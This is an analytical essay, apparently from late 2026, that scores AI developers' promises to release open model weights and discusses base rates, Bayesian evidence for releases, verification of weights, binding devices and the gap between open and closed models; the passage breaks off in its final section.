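The table lists eight specific promises of open release, from xAI's about Grok 1 in March 2024 to Moonshot's about Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and what each developer later did. A promise counts as kept if the developer published the weights within the time it had given, late if it published them after that, and narrowed if it published them on worse terms than promised. Words in quotation marks are the developer's own, and the rest are paraphrases.

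| Model | Promise | Due | Weights published | What came out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | 11 March 2024: open source "this week" | 17 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | Base model under Apache 2.0 | Kept |
| OpenAI's open model | 31 March 2025: "in months" | Later in 2025 | 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss, in two sizes | Kept |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025: "We're also previewing Llama 4 Behemoth" | No date | Never | Nothing | Unfulfilled |
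| Grok 3 | August 2025: "will be made open source in about 6 months" | About late February 2026 | Not by September 2026 | Nothing | Unfulfilled |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026: open-source release to follow the launch | After launch | July 2026 | Weights under a custom licence | Narrowed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 10 August 2026: weights for a version of it in coming weeks | About September 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Late |
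| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026: weights by the end of the month | 31 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | Weights, with limits on hosting | Kept |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026: weights on 4 November | 4 November 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Weights | Kept |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, Behemoth's most of all, and the developers' histories explain why.

### Meta's turn away from open weights and back

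In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, but the weights leaked soon afterwards. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone who accepted the licence could download the main models of each generation. In April 2024, Meta said it was still training a Llama 3 model with more than 400 billion parameters. It published the weights that July as Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time.

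A year later, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, a very large model that was still unfinished. Meta called it "our most powerful yet", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Behemoth was to serve as a teacher for the smaller models, which learned from its answers. Developers had good reason to expect Meta to release Behemoth too, because it had published every earlier flagship Llama, including one it had announced in mid-training, though a strict reader would leave Behemoth out of the table because a preview is not a promise.

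Meta's Behemoth model may have failed for technical reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If that is why it failed, the case shows the risk of relying on a model that does not exist yet more than it shows whether Meta was willing to share.

Meta then rebuilt its AI division. It paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's pivot away from open models to that deal. A few weeks after the deal, Zuckerberg warned in his July 2025 letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened.

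The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. It was the first time Meta had launched its main language model closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* overstates this by calling it Meta's first AI model without open weights, since Meta had also not released Movie Gen, its 2024 video generator. *Life After Llama* reports that programmers who had built projects on Llama were worried. Zuckerberg tried to reassure them. He wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

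The Next Web (2026) doubted the suggestion that the closure was temporary. In its view, Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals and did not want to give them its new architecture.

In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics processor (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). That was enough to keep the promise Zuckerberg made on Threads, although Glimmer is about one twenty-seventh the size of the model Meta published in October.

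Meta made its promise about the larger model the same day. It said it would open the weights for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* gave the timing as "in coming weeks", and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gave it as "in the next few weeks". Muse Spark Open arrived 66 days later. Meta could claim that nine and a half weeks kept its word, but the table marks the release "late" because most people who hear "the next few weeks" in early August would expect the weights by mid-September.

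By October Meta also had its newer Wonder models, which it kept closed. The Next Web was wrong if it expected Muse Spark to stay closed, but it was right that Meta had become less willing to give away its newest work. In the Llama years Meta published the largest model it had finished, whereas in 2026 it published one it had already replaced.

### xAI's lengthening delays

Musk promised on Monday 11 March 2024 that xAI would open-source Grok that week, TRT World reported. By Sunday the files were on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok*. Grok was then about four months old. xAI released the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, according to its *grok-1* page on Hugging Face. It published only the base model, without the extra training that had turned it into a chatbot.

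Musk had a good reason to release Grok promptly. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has now been open sourced* points out that he had sued OpenAI less than two weeks earlier for abandoning its original ideals. He would have looked inconsistent if his own company had kept its model closed.

The next release took longer. When Grok 3 launched in February 2025, Musk said xAI would open each model once its successor was fully out, and he expected Grok 3 to be mature enough for xAI to open Grok 2 "within a few months". xAI released the Grok 2 weights six months later, in August, when the model was a year old, under its own restrictive licence. It published the finished model but not the base version or the training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry.

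Few people seem to have wanted xAI's open release of *Grok 2*. In September 2026 its Hugging Face page showed 9,066 downloads for the previous month, and none of the hosting providers that sell access to models through the site offered it.

Musk announced the Grok 2 release and promised an open release of Grok 3 in the same post, according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). In *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, Alomar misread the promise as meaning that Grok 3 would first launch in six months, although xAI had already launched it in February.

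In early February 2026, with the six months nearly up, somebody asked Musk on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he replied "Yes". He was only repeating his promise from August, although TechBriefly reported that this "fulfills a pledge". Less than a week earlier, Musk had announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, was acquiring xAI, so the promise now also depended on SpaceX's plans.

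The deadline passed at the end of that month. Evidence from September 2026 suggests that xAI had still not published the weights:

- On GitHub, SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, had nine public repositories, and only one of them, grok-1, was a model. This is weak evidence by itself, because xAI had put Grok 2 on Hugging Face and never on GitHub.
- On its Hugging Face page for Grok 2, the company did not mention a newer open model. It would have had no particular need to.
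- Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* states outright that Grok 3 was still unreleased a year after the promise. It is an unsigned summary of a Reddit discussion, so it deserves little weight alone, but it agrees with the rest.

xAI released Grok 1's weights six days after Musk promised them, and Grok 2's after six months. It had still not released Grok 3's a year after his promise. If it published them after September, they were more than six months late.

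The company still releases some of its software openly. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) announced that the company had published the source code of its coding agent, the program that gives a language model access to a user's files and tools. People can run the agent with a model on their own machines. But the code includes no model weights, and a free agent may well bring customers to SpaceXAI's paid models, so the company gives up much less by publishing the code than it would by publishing Grok 3.

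### OpenAI's return to open weights

Before 2025, the last language model OpenAI had released openly was GPT-2, in 2019. Sam Altman had considered another long before the company promised one. On 1 October 2022 he wrote to the board that he would like to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI had just published a popular image generator.) The email became public in the Musk trial, and Willison (2026) reprinted it.

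OpenAI did not release such a model for almost three years. It had promised nothing to anyone outside the company, so the plan doesn't belong in the table, but it shows that a company can sincerely intend to release a model soon and still take years to do it.

Altman's reasons were that a free model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He expected it to hurt newcomers who train models, because investors have little reason to fund something a large company already gives away. Defenders of open release usually say that it helps newcomers compete, and it would still help start-ups that only build on models.

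On 31 March 2025, OpenAI said it would release an open model "in months" but gave no specific date. It also published a form asking developers what they wanted from the model. In June, Altman moved the release from that month to later in the summer. On 11 July, he postponed a launch planned for the following week, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take weights back once they were out.

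OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. This kept the promise it made in March but missed the dates it gave in summer. The release came about three weeks later than it had planned in July.

OpenAI built gpt-oss to give away. Two days after releasing it, the company launched its new flagship, GPT-5, without releasing the weights. OpenAI had never promised to open its best model, so a verdict of "kept" means much less here than it would for Llama 3.1 405B.

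### Mistral and Moonshot

Mistral made its name with open weights, releasing its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0 in September 2023. It then began to restrict its larger models. Mistral Large was available only as a service in February 2024. Its successor, Large 2, came with weights that July, but only for research and non-commercial use. In May 2025 the company launched Medium 3 as a closed model and hinted that it would openly release something "large" after a few more weeks of work. Large 3 followed under Apache 2.0 in December, about seven months later.

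When Mistral opened the API for Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it promised to release the weights by the end of the month. When they arrived, news.at noted that the company had kept its promise. But according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Mistral had also given a specific date, 27 October. Measured against that date, the release was two days late. A two-day delay would harm hardly anyone, but a reader's verdict on whether Mistral kept its promise can depend on which report they read.

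Mistral used the wait for testing, and gave security specialists and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions before the public release.

In January 2025 Moonshot published a paper on its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, but did not release the weights. It released the weights of Kimi K2 that July. In July 2026 it offered Kimi K3 through its own services for a short time before publishing the weights. People who wanted to run K3 privately could then do so. However, Moonshot had spoken of an open-source licence, and the one it published requires large hosting providers to negotiate. The table therefore lists this promise as "narrowed". Mistral's licence for Large 4 restricts hosts at least as much, but Mistral's promise concerned only the weights.

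On 23 October 2026 Moonshot said it would publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it did. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model is the same size as K3, with more training for coding and long tasks, and was already available in Kimi's apps and through the API. TechNode calls it Moonshot's flagship, so Moonshot, unlike Meta, did not wait until it had something better to sell before releasing the weights.

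### DeepSeek and Alibaba

In July 2024, the Chinese outlet 36Kr asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whether the company would eventually close its models, as others had. He said flatly that it would not. He argued that closed source gives only brief protection when a technology changes this quickly, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that kept learning.

He has mostly kept his word. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1, its first full reasoning model, in January 2025, and has since released its main models under permissive licences. One model it did not release was R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1 that people could use on its website from November 2024. DeepSeek said then that open-source models were "coming soon". Two months later it published the finished R1, but it never released the preview.

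DeepSeek usually publishes a model's weights when it announces the model, or even before, so it has rarely needed to promise a release. It therefore hardly appears in a table of promises, although it is one of the most consistent publishers in the field.

Alibaba has openly released dozens of Qwen models, but for a long time it only sold access to the strongest, which it calls Max. Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, was closed. At the company's conference that September, chief executive Eddie Wu said that Alibaba had chosen to make Qwen open and wanted it to become the Android of AI. At the same event, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, which was also closed.

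Both can be true, since Google publishes the core of Android but keeps many of its own apps and services proprietary. But anyone who took Wu to mean that Alibaba would open everything was mistaken. By 2026 the company had opened more, publishing the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max, though it restricted commercial use of the full-sized version.

Alibaba has also broken a promise that few people remember. In February 2025, its Qwen team previewed a reasoning model called QwQ-Max and wrote that it planned to release both QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max "soon" under Apache 2.0. It had published neither by April, when it moved on to the Qwen3 generation and people's attention shifted to the newer models.

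### What the base rate is, and how easily it moves

The base rate is the share of comparable past promises that developers kept. Developers released the weights in six of the eight cases in the table (75 per cent). In four of the eight (50 per cent), they did so on time and on the promised terms.

The timing of the promise seems to matter a great deal. Grok 1, Kimi K3, Muse Spark 1.2, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were all finished models that their developers expected to publish within days or weeks, and the developers released the weights of all five. The other three promises involved an unfinished model or a long wait, and of these only OpenAI's was kept. Meta dropped Behemoth, and xAI missed its date for Grok 3.

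There is good reason to expect such a difference, because a developer that promises to release a model's weights in three weeks already knows how good the model is, what its rivals are selling and roughly how much revenue it will give up. Over six months all of this can change, and the company can change owners, as xAI did.

Still, five kept promises are a small sample. If developers kept promises like these only 55 per cent of the time, they would still keep five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Two of the five promises also came from Moonshot, so those two are not really independent.

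Four cases from the histories above are specific enough to add:

- Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta announced in mid-training and published on time
- DeepSeek's open reasoning model, which was "coming soon" and came in two months
- Grok 2, published later than Musk had suggested
- Alibaba's Max models of February 2025, which it did not publish as planned

| Promises counted | Weights published | Kept in full |
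|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Finished models due within weeks | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Unfinished models or longer waits | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| All twelve | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Finished models due within weeks, with additions | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Unfinished models or longer waits, with additions | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

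The overall rates don't change, but most of the difference between the groups disappears. Only Alibaba's promise joins the short-term group, because Qwen2.5-Max was already on sale and "soon" suggests weeks. The other additions all ended in a release. On this evidence, a developer that promises to release a finished model within weeks will probably do so, though perhaps late or with restrictions. The reason to distrust longer-term promises about particular models comes more from the incentives than from the count.

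General pledges are harder to score, because nobody has agreed on what counts as keeping them. Four of them are OpenAI's founding statement that it would "seek to open source technology", Liang's answer to 36Kr, Wu's open route for Qwen, and Zuckerberg's April 2026 remark about the Muse family. All four developers published some open model afterwards, but only DeepSeek has kept publishing its strongest models. The share of pledges kept is therefore 100 per cent if any open model counts, and 25 per cent if developers must keep releasing their strongest.

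The second test is unfair to Zuckerberg, who did not say which models he would open. But it is the one that matters if the aim is to stop a few companies from holding the most advanced AI. Anyone who assumes that a general pledge covers the best models will usually be wrong.

### Promises that nobody counted

Both tables include only promises that somebody remembered, which seriously weakens any base rate drawn from them. A promise is more likely to be remembered if a release follows, because reporters then look back at the announcement, as news.at did with Mistral's. People remember Musk's missed deadline for Grok 3 because he is famous and gave a number of months. A vague promise from a less famous team, about a model soon replaced by a better one, tends to be forgotten without anyone declaring it broken, as almost happened with Alibaba's promise about QwQ-Max.

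Forgotten promises could change the rate a lot. If developers made another eight that are now forgotten, and published weights for only two of them, the true rate would be eight out of sixteen, or 50 per cent, instead of the 75 per cent in the table. Nobody knows how many forgotten promises there were. The tables also over-represent large companies and promises reported in English, and each of the less publicised Chinese developers may have made several promises that the tables miss.

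Kept promises can also be forgotten, which makes developers' record look worse than it is. A developer that releases a small model on the promised day gets no headlines, and there may be many such cases. But people who wanted a model complain when it does not come, and the complaint about Grok 3 persisted on Reddit after most of the press had lost interest. Even so, forgetting probably makes developers look better on balance, because they have good reason to publicise a release and no reason to announce that they have dropped one.

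The way to avoid the problem is to record each promise's wording and date when a developer makes it, then score the whole list later. Adding more famous cases can't fix a list made in hindsight.

### How well AI companies keep voluntary commitments

Researchers have done something similar for promises about safety. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated images. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024. The companies all signed the same text, so nobody reviewing them can leave out the commitments that were forgotten.

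Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each indicator, they searched what the company itself had published up to the end of 2024. The company got one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise.

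The sixteen companies scored 53 per cent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on the three indicators for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

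A company could score low without having broken its word. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had mostly not committed to publishing evidence, and that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. The first seven companies' commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company that built no such model had very few obligations under them.

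A high score, by contrast, may overstate a commitment's effect, since the method can't separate what a company did because of the commitment from what it would have done anyway. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without signing anything. The same problem applies to releases such as Grok 1, which Musk had other reasons to publish.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of the twenty with a published policy. One of the twelve, xAI, had published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

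These rates of 53 and 60 per cent are close to the share of release promises that developers kept in full, but mostly by coincidence. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure across many small tasks and METR counted documents, whereas a release is a single costly act that anybody can check by trying to download the file. The studies are more useful for what they found about wording. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criteria because the commitments were too vague to score as written, and they recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show it had been met. Moonshot's promise about Kimi K3.1 Pro would meet that standard because it named a model and a day, but Zuckerberg's promise of "new open source models" would not.

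## What evidence would show that a release will happen

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Until then, anyone who wanted to run the model themselves had to judge from the available evidence whether Moonshot would keep its promise.

Something is evidence for a release if people are more likely to see it when the release is coming than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

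likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the weights come out on time) ÷ P(sign, if they don't)

Suppose 90% of developers who release a model praised openness beforehand, but so did 80% of those who never release one. Praise is then only about 1.1 times as common among developers who release (0.9 ÷ 0.8), so it is very weak evidence of a coming release, even though it precedes nearly every one. A sign shown by only 50% of developers who release and 5% of those who never do would be much stronger evidence, because it is 10 times as common among those who release.

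### Four things that all have to hold

A developer will release a model if it intends to and is ready to, the law and its own contracts allow the release, and nobody stops it. An owner, a board or a government may have the power to veto a release even if the law and the contracts allow it.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out in July that giving away K3 could spread it far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help the company compete with American developers who keep their weights private. Moonshot had the same reasons to release K3.1 Pro. It was clearly close to ready, since customers were already using the model. Government permission was a little less certain. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, China had proposed export controls a week before the launch that would ban exports of AI technology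 for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment, so it was unlikely to take effect by 4 November.

A government veto is harder to predict. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns a month before K3's launch. A government can withdraw closed models like these after launch, but it has to block open weights before anyone downloads them.

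A release can't be more likely than the least likely of these four things. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a government will block the release, the chance of release is at most 60 per cent, however much work the engineers have finished.

### Signs from weak to strong

The table ranks eight signs that a release will happen. The last column gives the main reason each sign might appear without a release, which limits its likelihood ratio.

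| Sign, weakest first | Mainly evidence of | Why it might appear without a release |
|---|---|---|
| General praise of openness | Intention | It costs nothing, and developers of closed models offer it too |
| A named model | Intention | The developer can drop the model or replace it |
| A date | Intention and readiness | Dates slip, usually at the cost of some embarrassment |
| A published licence | Intention | A lawyer can write one before the model is finished |
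| Support code in public inference software | Readiness | The developer may want it for its own paid service |
| Completed safety testing | Readiness, sometimes permission | Closed models go through tests too, and the results may be bad |
| Agreements with hosting providers | Intention and readiness | Hosts can sell a model under contract while the public has no download |
| The files themselves | All four | They may be incomplete or the wrong files |

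A release date is stronger evidence when other people have planned around it. For K3, the team behind vLLM, open-source software that many hosts use to run models, asked Moonshot to announce the model first and publish the weights on a later date. vLLM (2026) explains that engineers who have to finish their support code at the moment of a launch face a deadline that keeps moving. With a separate release date, Moonshot could settle the final files, the engineers would have a fixed period for testing, and everybody else would get "a public, bounded expectation". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) set the date at 27 July, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) confirmed that day that the weights were public and vLLM's support was working. Missing this date would have wasted the work of engineers Moonshot needs for its next model, whereas an executive who misses a date given in a social media post mostly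 disappoints readers.

Support code varies in how much it does. Before K3's release, the vLLM team had code that ran parts of the model on 16 processors and passed correctness checks. SGLang's *Kimi K3* (2026) shows that the developers of SGLang, a rival program, had published a branch of their code and tested settings for running K3 while its weights were still only scheduled for release. The early code for K3.1 did much less. According to *月之暗面公布 Kimi K3.1 预热视频，发布日期暂未官宣*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a contributor added K3.1 support to SGLang on 19 October with 107 tests. The code only put conversations into the format K3.1 expects, but it cited a specific revision of a K3.1 repository on Hugging Face that the public couldn't open yet. This suggested that Moonshot had already set up a place for the files. A K3.1 identifier that developers had found in Moonshot's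 API system in September was weaker evidence, because Moonshot would have needed one for a closed model too.

Some of the best evidence that a model will be released becomes public only after the release. Huawei's engineers studied K3.1 Pro in advance and had it running on the company's Ascend processors on release day, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署* (2026), published a day later. Huawei was therefore in a much better position than the public to predict the release.

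Safety testing is evidence that a release will be allowed only if somebody would act on a bad result. Before K3's weights came out, Forkast reported an evaluation in which the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights anyway. For K3.1 Pro, the company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking-related material from the training data and reported that the model scored 81.0 per cent on an internal hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without such measures. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified the results. The results were still some evidence that a release was coming, because Moonshot had addressed its own stated reason for holding back.

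A hosting provider spends its own money to prepare for a release, so its preparations are some evidence that the release will happen. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes setting aside Nvidia GB300 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 linked processors, and running K3 on pre-release versions of vLLM and SGLang. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that on the day the weights came out, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already offered K3 from seven providers, most at about Moonshot's own price. Those providers had presumably prepared well beforehand. But a host may be preparing for a model the public will never be able to download, as Microsoft did when it sold access to OpenAI's closed models.

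A countdown is little more evidence that a release will happen than an announced date. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a clock for Moonshot's K3, the name of the planned repository and a count of 230 people waiting, but Moonshot could still have let the clock run out without releasing the model. A change of mind or a veto comes too late only once the files are public and people have copied them.

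### From a base rate to a probability

To combine several signs, it is easiest to work in odds. A probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1, because the event happens three times for every time it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This example estimates the chance that anyone could download the weights of K3.1 Pro by the end of 4 November. The base rate must use only what people knew on 23 October. Of the eight promises counted earlier, two were still pending that day, this one and Mistral's. Developers had published weights on time in three of the other six (counting K3, despite its narrower licence), so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

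| Evidence | Seen if the weights come on time | Seen if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A date less than two weeks away | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A licence ready to use | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Support code | 80% | 40% | 2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The licence gets a low ratio because Moonshot could reuse K3's terms whether or not it was about to release anything. Moonshot largely reused them, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

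Each row's ratio assumes that the evidence in the rows above is already known. This matters most for the support code. A developer that has set a date and chosen a licence has probably also asked engineers to prepare, so the code is weaker evidence than it would be alone. If the code's ratio would be 5 on its own, multiplying by 5 here would give odds of 30 to 1 and a chance of failure of about 3 per cent instead of 8. A probability from a forecasting site such as Metaculus needs the same caution, because its forecasters have also seen the date and the code.

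The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who starts at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3) ends at 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1).

A missing sign is also evidence. If there had been no support code on the evening of 3 November, the ratio would have been 20 per cent divided by 60 per cent, or one third. The odds of a release would have fallen from 6:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

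A release may not go ahead as planned, even when every sign is good. OpenAI postponed its open model in July 2025, less than two weeks before it was due.

### A pledge about a model nobody has built

Suppose a company promises in 2026 that in 2030 it will publish the weights of a model far stronger than anything it can build today. The four general pledges counted earlier give a base rate of 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3, for developers that keep publishing their strongest models. Using invented numbers again, suppose the company's praise of openness has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises the probability to 27 per cent. The date might have a ratio of only 1.2, because the people who set it may have left within four years, and this raises the probability to 31 per cent.

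Most of the stronger signs can't exist yet. Engineers can't write support code for a design nobody has chosen, testers have no model to test, and hosting providers don't know what hardware the model will need. The company could publish a licence now but replace it before 2030.

The lack of these signs isn't evidence against the pledge either, because in 2026 there is no support code whether or not the company will keep its word. The likelihood ratio for the missing code is therefore about 1, whereas just before a release it was one third. An outsider who starts with an estimate of about a 30 per cent chance of release may have to keep that estimate for years.

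Even 30 per cent may be too high. If the company is in the lead by 2030, it will have more to lose by releasing, for the reasons given earlier. Nobody knows what the law will be, and governments have more reason to veto the release of a more capable model.

### Checking that the weights are the advertised model

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version it released for download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

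The easiest things to check are the model's size and design. The download should be about as large as the parameter count implies. For K3, the files should also describe 896 experts, of which the router picks 16 for each token. K3.1 Pro is the same size but adds a layer type called sparse attention, so outsiders would quickly notice if Moonshot had uploaded K3 under the new name. They could not tell from the design alone whether Moonshot had uploaded a weaker version of K3.1 Pro from earlier in its training.

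A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the model file on the day it announces the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the hash still matched on release day, the file hadn't changed since the announcement, and a host that had received an early copy could confirm this. Comparing a download with a hash listed beside it only shows that the file arrived intact.

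The hash doesn't show that the developer's own service runs the same file. To check that, outsiders have to send the same prompts to the API and to their own copy and compare the answers. They need many answers because a model's output is partly random. If each version answers 500 test questions and gets about 80 per cent right, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points between two independent runs. With 5,000 questions, that falls to about 1.6 points.

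*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. For 11 of the services, the answers differed by more than chance could explain. A host may have compressed the weights to save money, for example, which is not necessarily dishonest but does change the product.

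A lower benchmark score doesn't prove that a developer has swapped the model, because the score also depends on the harness, the program that gives the model its tasks and handles its tools. Moonshot AI's K3 scored 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with the company's own harness, very close to the 67.3 it got on the official leaderboard with a different one. But Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if a harness doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Someone who reruns the tests with an unsuitable harness could therefore get much worse results from the same model.

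Before the weights are released, outsiders can test only the hosted service. Outsiders tested K3 this way, and Chen reports that the evaluation company Vals AI ranked it second overall. These results are independent, but they measure whatever the developer is running on its own machines, including any hidden instructions or filters. Outsiders can't reproduce them from the weights until the weights are public.

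Even then, outsiders could not check some claims. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 61.2 per cent on Kimi Code Bench 3.0, against 55.95 for K3, but that benchmark is internal to Moonshot. To check the claim that filtering the training data lowered the hacking score, an outsider would need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has most reason to keep private.

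### Devices that could bind a developer

A developer that intends to keep a distant promise can limit its own ability to break it, which helps if evidence about the promise is scarce. Four arrangements from other fields could be adapted to do this for model weights.

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes have the supplier deposit its source code with an escrow agent, who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could deposit finished weights in the same way, with instructions to publish them on a set date. The release would then go ahead even if the developer changed its mind. The agent would have to protect a very valuable file from theft and run the checks above to confirm that the deposit was genuine. A developer can't deposit a model that doesn't exist yet, so for a model due in 2030 it could only promise to make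 the deposit later.

A contract can be evidence that a developer will release a model that doesn't exist yet, if the penalty for withholding it is large enough. In the earlier example, the penalty would have to exceed $750 million to change the decision of the developer that had taken the lead. American courts generally won't enforce a sum meant to punish a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes, and the loss from an unreleased model is hard to estimate. The other party might also settle for a smaller payment. A reward avoids much of this difficulty. Future users could pay into a fund that the developer collects only if it publishes the weights by the agreed date.

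Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced, a company publishes its code with limits on commercial use, and each version automatically switches to an open source licence after at most four years. A similar clause could end Moonshot's restrictions on large hosts after two years, without any further decision by Moonshot. Such a clause makes a promise about future terms very credible, but only for weights people already have.

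Governments can make release a condition of public money or computing time. The European Commission asked the winners of its 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A winner could therefore comply without publishing any weights. A stricter funder could withhold the last payment until the files were public and had passed the checks. The developers closest to the frontier are the hardest to bind this way because they can raise tens of billions of dollars privately and turn the grant down.

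Before a model is built, contracts and funding conditions are the most useful evidence that it will be released. Escrow and delayed licences become useful only once the developer has something to deposit or publish.

All four could also bind a developer that has a good reason to change its mind. If an escrow agent had been instructed to publish OpenAI's open model on a fixed date, it would have released the weights even though OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety tests. The developer usually knows most about a new model's dangers, and it may discover them only after training. It would be reckless to commit unconditionally, years ahead, to publishing a far stronger model.

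Release could depend on a test by someone independent of the developer. The contract would say which dangerous abilities to test for, how much the model may add to what people can already do with existing tools, and how long the testers have. The agent would publish the model if it passed, and otherwise keep it until a revised version passed. Release would still require a safety judgement, but the testers would make it instead of the company, which stands to earn more by keeping the model closed. Meta's independent directors, by contrast, can't make the company publish a model that passes.

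An independent test resolves most of the objection, but tests written in 2026 may miss the dangers of a model built in 2030. The testers would therefore need some power to revise them, and each revision would give the developer a chance to lobby for a stricter test. A developer that had changed its mind about the release could also delay handing over the model, or let it fail the test and never fix it. The contract could treat a late submission as a breach, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had failed a safety test on purpose.

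## How far downloadable models trail the strongest ones

A developer can release a downloadable model on schedule and still leave its users with a much less capable model than the best closed one, which other people pay to use. Researchers measure this capability gap in months or in points on a benchmark index, which is a weighted average of a model's scores on several tests. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same pair of models.

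### Months and points

Researchers measure the gap in months from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model matched it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November with 153.5, so K2.6 was about five months behind.

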